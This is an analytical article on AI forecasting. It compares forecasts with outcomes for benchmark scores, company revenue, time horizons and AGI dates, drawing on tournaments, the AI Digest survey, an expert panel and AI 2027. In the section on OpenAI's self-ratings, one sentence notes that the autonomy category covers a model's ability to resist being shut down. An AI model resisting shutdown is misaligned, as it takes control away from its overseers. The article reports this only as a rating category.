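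Comparisons can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez revised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000.

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or specialists. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the specialists had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A median date for AGI should also be less sensitive to wording than an estimate of extinction risk, since people have more practice with chances near 50%. But wording could well affect estimates of a very low probability of AGI by an early date,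 and the tournament includes one such estimate.

### What resolves in 2030

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The AI questions on the institute's list are:

- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists
- when the first publicly known advanced AI appears
- how much the US spends on computer research and development
- what share of people in OECD countries, mostly rich ones, are in the labor force
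- what percentage of US GDP comes from software and information services

There are also forecasts of 2030 scores on the same three benchmarks, but the two groups gave similar answers to those.

Superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1% chance of a yes, and the specialists gave it 9%. The two groups' Brier scores will be almost the same if the answer is no, but if it is yes, the specialists will score better, with 0.83 against the superforecasters' 0.98. Relying on Bostrom's judgment avoids arguments about whether AI meets a long definition, but his standard might be stricter or looser than the forecasters assumed.

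The groups differed much more on the labor and GDP questions, which test whether AI has changed the economy, than on capability. The specialists' median date for an advanced AI defined by a long list of abilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the AI specialists gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of such growth by 2070 at 3.75%.

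Karger's explanation is that someone can expect very capable AI and still think that regulation and gradual adoption will keep growth from jumping. The benchmark results are evidence against the superforecasters' view of capability, but they hardly test this view of the economy. AGI by Bostrom's standard could exist by 2030 while labor force participation has barely changed. The specialists would then have been closer on AGI, but the superforecasters could still be right to doubt explosive growth.

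## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The remaining AI questions from the 2022 tournament won't resolve until 2030, but one-year forecasts can be checked much sooner. At the end of 2024, people in the field were arguing about whether AI progress was about to stall. In response, the website AI Digest ran a survey of 11 questions about the state of AI on December 31, 2025. The survey drew 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

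The organizers found participants through Twitter, a mailing list and their own contacts, so most probably already followed AI closely. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the organizers, reports that 73% of participants claimed professional or academic experience in AI. Of those, 80% had five years or less, so only about 15% of all participants had more than five years.

Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their 2030 median isn't directly comparable with the 2047 date from the survey of AI researchers, because Binksmith and colleagues asked only about "every cognitive task", so a machine could qualify without being able to do physical work such as wiring a house. Still, skeptics accuse people like these of believing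 the hype, and the survey shows how accurately they forecast one year ahead.

### Five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
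| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench gives 0 for leaving the starting code unchanged and 1 for matching a strong human solution, so scores above 1 are possible.

This is a much better record than the tournament's, although these forecasters were looking only a year ahead and had already seen ChatGPT. Their worst forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI infers two mistakes from the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend in scores. Many also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because skill at hacking would bring them unwelcome scrutiny.

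The organizers also gave respondents an outdated best Cybench score of 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Adding that to 45% gives 72%, so the outdated score could account for about half of the 20-point error.

Epoch AI describes the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but it wrote that when it had the outcome as 66.3%. Against the corrected score, the forecast was almost 13 points too low. AI had caught up with the computer science students who set the human standard of 72.4%, whereas respondents had expected it to close only most of the gap. (The benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the scores from the start and end of the year aren't strictly comparable.)

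Respondents' only clear overestimate was of the top score on SWE-Bench Verified. They reasoned that companies train their models specifically for this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly to the ceiling once they start to improve. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested.

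The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and people who answered after it were about 10 points too high. Pooling the two groups gave 40%, which was not the median of either.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark, with an average of 81%. This is only limited evidence of good calibration, because everyone was forecasting the same five numbers. If the typical guess is close, most people's ranges will include the outcome even if their ranges are too narrow in general. On the revenue question, where the typical guess was far off, only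 58% of the ranges included it.

### Revenue and public concern

The survey's respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the $4.7 billion starting figure that the survey gave respondents, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the year-end total at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold (16 / 4.7). The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given nearly $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue. Epoch AI's own correction is smaller, because many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Most of the error remains on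 either calculation, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

Some people may also have forecast total revenue for the year, which would be much lower than annualized revenue in December. Cotra, who took part, misread the question this way, and her answer of $17 billion was very close to the actual total for 2025. But she thinks the misreading didn't affect her answer, because she had multiplied the survey's annualized starting figure by a growth rate. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year.

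So even a group that expected HLMI by 2030 greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for AI within a year. Revenue reflects AI's effect on society more directly than a benchmark score does, but it doesn't show how much more those customers produced. The $30 billion is also only about a thousandth of US GDP.

Respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern about AI. The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 fewer than 0.5% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, about the share that named crime in April 2025, but the outcome was about 0.6%. A few respondents had expected more than 5% because they thought AI would cause visible job losses or a public scare about safety. Lowering all of these forecasts to correct for hype would have improved the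 one about public concern but made the revenue forecast worse.

### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

Four questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated its models' dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same rise for autonomy, which includes the ability to resist being shut down. Both ratings had risen to medium by April 2025.

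The forecast for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was only 30%, and Epoch AI counts that rise as having happened too. The forecast for the fourth area, persuasion, was 40%, but OpenAI stopped rating it.

The weapons result is open to dispute. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous. It was eventually resolved as yes because, according to Epoch AI, a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met the old standard. If that question counts, the three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14.

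Under the old standard, a model could earn the high rating by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was too difficult, and Epoch AI agrees. But these respondents underestimated how much models would help novices, and that help was enough for a high rating. The ratings describe what a model can do in tests, so a high one doesn't mean that anyone has used AI to make a weapon.

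### Early and late timelines

Epoch AI compared the benchmark forecasts of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The early group averaged −0.014 and the late group averaged 0.059, on a leaderboard where scores run from about −6 to 2 and higher is better. This small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for HLMI, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. Respondents with earlier and later HLMI dates scored equally well, which is a good reason to reject this inference. If accuracy on benchmarks were evidence for an early date, those with later dates should have scored worse.

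The two groups' forecasts for 2025 did differ somewhat. The early group tended to forecast higher scores on FrontierMath, for example. But people can also agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Someone can expect RE-Bench scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how AI would perform in real AI research, where the code runs to millions of lines and feedback is slow.

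The comparison also provides little evidence about very long timelines, because hardly any respondents expected HLMI as late as 2070. Half expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the late group had dates in the 2030s.

Some people with early dates did very well individually. Three members of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though these are only the ones who agreed to be named. They did especially well on Cybench and on public concern, where they expected less change than most people. They did worst on SWE-Bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

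### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25. Its questions cover the period to December 31, so there are no results yet. Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors report had forecast transformative AI around 2050, also published forecasts that January. Some of them are now close enough to their deadline to judge.

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, even though she overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath and, in her words, "completely bombed" the revenue question. Her rank measures only how she did relative to the other entrants, most of whom also got revenue wrong.

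| Measure | Value when Cotra forecast | Median for end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | not given |
| Annualized revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
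| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take a person. They had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this estimate to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. If she had assumed a doubling every four months, she would have got about 39 hours.

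Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of about 12 hours was already half of her year-end figure. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She now guessed that the year-end horizon would be more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

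Cotra also wondered whether very long tasks differ in kind from short ones. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but a project that would take one person many months can often be split into pieces of a few weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, teams of them might be able to handle projects of almost any size, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

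Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The March revision was in the right direction but too large, so the January forecast is closer so far. A newer model could still change this before the end of the year.

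Even that is uncertain, because the measurements are rough. After Cotra made her forecast, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. METR (2026) also describes a later correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the November update added more tasks. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If the same adjustment applied to the new figure of 40 hours, the result would be 51 to 59 hours, and the March guess of 100 would be the closer one.

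Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, almost exactly matched the existing trend of 15.5 points a year and was too low. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The size of the miss is uncertain because sources differ on GPT-6 Astra's score. The same newsletter gave it 169, while Lee gave it 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The revenue forecast can't be checked until December's figures are available.

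In January Cotra also listed five things she thought AI still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, with about 80% confidence in each. They included organizing a wedding for 100 guests and writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so she was wrong about the paper, unless "from scratch" means that the AI must also choose the problem. At 80% confidence, she should have expected to be wrong about one of the five.

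Her most consequential forecast was a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Her test was whether the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed high, but by March she thought it was about right again.

Newsroom America reports that a METR study in November found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That estimate compares researchers who have AI with researchers who don't, whereas Cotra's test removes the researchers. Other evidence suggests that companies still need the researchers. When METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, its staff found none of their designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard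 expected of an employee.

Full automation by December 31 therefore looks very unlikely. If it doesn't happen, that will barely count against Cotra's 10% forecast or test her view that automation is much more likely within three to five years.

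## A standing panel of experts, 2025 and 2026

When a survey draws different people each year, its median can change even if nobody changes their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has avoided this problem since June 2025 by repeatedly surveying the same people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. About once a month, it asks five or six questions of a few hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Some questions have answers within months and others concern 2040 or later, so the institute can eventually check whether people who forecast the near future well also differ from the rest in their long-range forecasts.

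### Who is on the panel

The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It invited heavily cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. By the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

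Most of the people on the institute's lists did not take part. The lists held about 4,000 names and produced 280 panelists, or 7%, roughly half the response rate of the 2023 survey of AI researchers. (The other 59 presumably joined because someone already invited had recommended them.)

The people who joined also differed from those who didn't. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the original invitation list. Employees of top AI labs were 18% of that list but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the panel resembled the list, which meant counting each top-lab employee about twice, and the results barely changed. But this weighting assumes that the lab employees who answered think like the ones who didn't, which is hard to check.

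The institute also recruited 60 of the 67 superforecasters it invited, and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had already taken part in the institute's longer studies, so they are probably more engaged than the average American, even after weighting for age, income, education and party.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters receive $1,000. The institute adds prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, and the median expert spent 44 minutes. Despite the payments, the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, and by another 4% in the third. If the people who leave have unusual views, the panel's average changes even though nobody has changed their mind.

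Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts as groups, but people within each group disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues measured this by pooling everyone's forecasts and splitting the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2] + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of expert $i$'s forecast and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance. The first term is the uncertainty within individual experts' forecasts, and the second is the disagreement between experts. Across the first three rounds, the two terms were almost equal, at 49% and 51% of the total. Someone who knew which expert to believe would therefore still face, on average, about half the variance.

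### The AGI dates

In the eighth round, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen if it did. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This definition is demanding because one kind of desk job that AI can't do well is enough to delay the date.

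The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, the median expert's 25%, 50% and 75% dates were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

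The 2057 date comes from drawing a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

These overall figures are approximate because the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 50%, 20% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 30%, 16% and 86%, and the median of those is 30%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

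Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters put advanced AI at 2060, later than its specialists, who put it at 2046. Superforecasters no longer look like the more skeptical group on AGI, but the definitions and many of the people were different, so the comparison doesn't measure how much anyone's forecast changed.

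A forecast of the panel's verdict can differ somewhat from a forecast of AI itself, because panelists could take years to accept that a system meets the definition, or could accept one too soon. The institute has committed to at least three years of surveys, but this question may need a panel in 2050 or later, and its members could be quite different people. The target is already somewhat ambiguous, because a footnote in the institute's own summary describes it as beating "top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

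### What changed in nine months

The institute had no AGI dates from an earlier round to compare with these. The first question it repeated was how much AI will affect society by 2040, which panelists rate on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for something as important as the rise of humans.

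Murphy and colleagues also give the Industrial Revolution as an example of Level 9, so Levels 9 and 10 together are close to the definition of transformative AI. In summer 2025, the average expert gave them a combined 32% chance by 2040. In spring 2026, the combined figure was 35% (24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10). The superforecasters' figure was 31.5%.

The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times provide a cleaner comparison. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individually, 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a level, and 11% moved down by more than a level, so many of the changes canceled out in the average.

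Averaging levels treats the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which it isn't. Comparing the level each panelist thought most likely avoids this problem. The share of experts who chose Level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, while the superforecasters' most common choice moved from Level 7 to Level 8. So the main change was that the panel became more confident that AI will be as important as electricity, with only a slight rise in confidence that it will be as important as the industrial revolution.

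The 35% chance of an effect that large by 2040 seems to clash with the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. This may be partly because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, and a confident minority can pull a mean well above the median. Someone could also expect AI to change society that much without ever outperforming professionals in every desk job.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

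AI has passed or nearly passed several of the panel's capability forecasts, some years early. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has published his own forecasts, which were higher than most.

| Measure | Panel's median | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems), 2030 | 75% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% | 23% | At least 33% |
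| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel medians come from the experts, except for revenue, where Todd reports the superforecasters' median for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. His own revenue forecast covered frontier AI companies in general, so the two aren't quite comparable.

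Only 23% of experts had expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI reached that score four years early. The best score on a fixed benchmark can't fall, so we already know that most of the panel underestimated progress on this one.

The programming forecast went out of date even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

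That score is weaker evidence than it seems, though. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no AI had solved before. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and trying many models makes a lucky score more likely. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole miss, because Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

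The time-horizon forecast shows more clearly where the panelists may have gone wrong. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching the median forecast of 3.4 hours by December 31 requires a doubling about every seven months, the average rate METR had measured from 2019 to early 2025. A doubling every four months, closer to the recent rate, would have given about 6.4 hours. The typical panelist may not have made this calculation, but the median matches what someone would forecast if they assumed the recent speedup was over.

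On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year. By November, METR's results suggested a 50% horizon of about a working week. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it is now roughly 7 to 10 hours, or two to three times what the experts expected.

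Experts also gave an even chance that AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. By the same rough estimate, AI may have reached that milestone already.

These misses all go in the same direction, but they aren't independent. Better programming ability raises scores on programming problems, lengthens time horizons, and is much of what customers pay for. A forecaster who misjudged the general speed of progress in 2025 would have got everything in the table wrong.

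### Todd's record

Todd did better than the typical panelist on each measure where the answer is clear, but his forecasts for both benchmarks were too low. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025. More than six months before Todd made his forecast, the followers of AI who answered the AI Digest survey had given a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025. Their accuracy was partly luck, but Todd says he was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical expert was even further off than he was.

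By his own count, three of his five panel forecasts fell within his stated ranges: those for the time horizon, revenue, and the share of work tasks done with AI. If he used the panel's usual ranges, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, about half of the outcomes should fall inside, so three out of five is in line with good calibration. The count doesn't reflect how badly the other two forecasts missed, and it includes the time-horizon and revenue forecasts, whose deadline is still a few weeks away.

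One mistake he identifies explains the benchmark misses well. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. But benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which doubling a very low score is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds a few points a year to a low score will therefore predict too little progress for several years, even if AI improves at a steady rate.

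### When the rules decide the answer

In the second round, the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%, with a quarter of them above 81% and a quarter below 30%. For 2030, the experts' and superforecasters' medians were both about 20%.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 makes these forecasts look much too cautious, and the 2054 date from the 2024 survey of researchers even more so. However, under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland,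 a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, says he gave 2027 only a 2% chance because of the two-year wait.

That was good reasoning about the question. A proof published in late 2026 can't qualify until late 2028, and the Clay Institute didn't decide that the proof of the Poincaré conjecture met the conditions until seven years after it was published. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as no, and the 2030 one could go either way.

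Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". Its Brier score is a poor 0.86 if a correct solution in 2026 is enough, but would be an excellent 0.005 under the panel's rules. The second score would result from the Clay Institute's caution rather than his judgment of AI.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the typical answer, and 80% for 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. The estimate turned out to be close, although a rival company announced the solution.

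Small details of wording mattered in the ninth round too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

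### Shares of the panel and probabilities

The panel's most disputed number comes from its first round. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer treatments on its own. The institute then asked them what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

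The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues called the former a "23% chance" of rapid progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

To see the difference, suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, this person expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 10% will choose it anyway. The expected share is then

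$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

The institute scores this question by squared error, so an answer of 26% should earn the best score. If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 10%. The figure a reader wants to know is 20%.

The probability can't be inferred from the share alone, because panelists with very different forecasts about AI can give the same answer. One might answer 30% because they see a 30% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will agree it was rapid. Another might answer 30% because they are sure progress will be moderate but expect 30% of their colleagues to call it rapid anyway.

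The authors defended asking the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. In that case a direct question about AI progress could not be scored, but the panel's votes could still be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the authors, also argued that it helps to ask a stubborn forecaster, who would say "rapid" whatever happens, to predict what his peers will say. Karger thought the problem did not greatly affect the paper's results, because several pieces of evidence support each of its five main findings.

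They did accept that the wording was wrong, and within a few weeks they had changed it to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction couldn't change the answers panelists had already given. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and if the authors could confuse a share with a probability, other panelists probably did too. The 23% is therefore likely to be an average of answers to different questions.

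A separate objection was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, leaving no option for people who expected less. One of the authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress would also count as slow. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The highlights of the ninth and tenth rounds, held between May and July 2026, include no new AGI dates but use the scenarios heavily. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert puts US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if progress by 2030 is rapid and 85 if it is slow. In the ninth round, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Turning these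 conditional forecasts into overall ones requires the probability of each scenario, which the 23% can't provide.

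## AI 2027 and forecasts that extrapolate a trend

The panel's scenarios describe where AI might be at the end of 2030 but not how it would get there. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on April 3, 2025, gives a month-by-month account that ends with machines far surpassing people by about the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, had written a similar forecast of the years to 2026 in a 2021 blog post. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says the older post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. Alexander was praising a colleague, since he also helped write *AI 2027*.

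### From task length to superintelligence

AI 2027 first estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI that does the programming work of an AI company's best engineers, only faster and more cheaply. It does this mainly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons until the tasks are long enough to make up an engineer's job. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

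AI 2027 then estimated how much such a coder would speed up AI research. Suppose human researchers would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that surpasses them at research as a whole. If the coder makes research go five times as fast, the four years shrink to less than ten months, or even less if the speed-up grows along the way. AI that automates only part of coding also brings later milestones closer.

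AI 2027 has a title year close to its authors' most likely year, which was earlier than their median. Most of them thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely single year, but the event they were forecasting could happen much later than that but not much earlier, which makes the median later. For example, someone might give an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 8% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, with the rest spread over later decades or never. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

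The title of AI 2027 doesn't reflect the range of its contributors' forecasts. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a median of around 2031 for AGI. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timeline model, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

### Extending the trend

The first step is simple enough to do on paper. Take as the target an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May 2026 was 3.1 hours, so the number of doublings still needed was

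$$\log_2\frac{167}{3.1} \approx 5.75$$

That takes 40 months if horizons double every seven months, and 25 months if they double every 4.3 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* supports either rate, depending on where the trend starts. It reports that horizons doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. At the 89-day rate, horizons would reach month-long tasks by autumn 2027.

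METR's November results give a later starting point. In those results, the 50% horizon is about a working week, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. The doubling time is 3.6 months.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 5.75 | September 2029 | June 2028 | January 2028 |
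| 80% horizon of 7 hours, November 2026 | 4.6 | July 2029 | July 2028 | April 2028 |
| 80% horizon of 10 hours, November 2026 | 4.1 | April 2029 | May 2028 | February 2028 |
| 50% horizon of 40 hours, November 2026 | 2.1 | February 2028 | August 2027 | July 2027 |

Requiring 50% reliability instead of 80% brings the date forward by 7 to 17 months. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the slope of METR's fitted curve, which is hard to estimate when a model can do nearly every task in the test.

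The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend between them steeper. Tasks that take eight hours or more matter most for recent models, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 in the new suite and estimated the times for the rest.

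A month-long horizon may also be the wrong target. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method. One is that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. If the right target is ten times longer, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds a year at the fastest rate in the table and nearly two years at the slowest.

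*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, predicted that the faster trend would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) made up a sizable share of spending on computation. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far.

### Curves that get steeper

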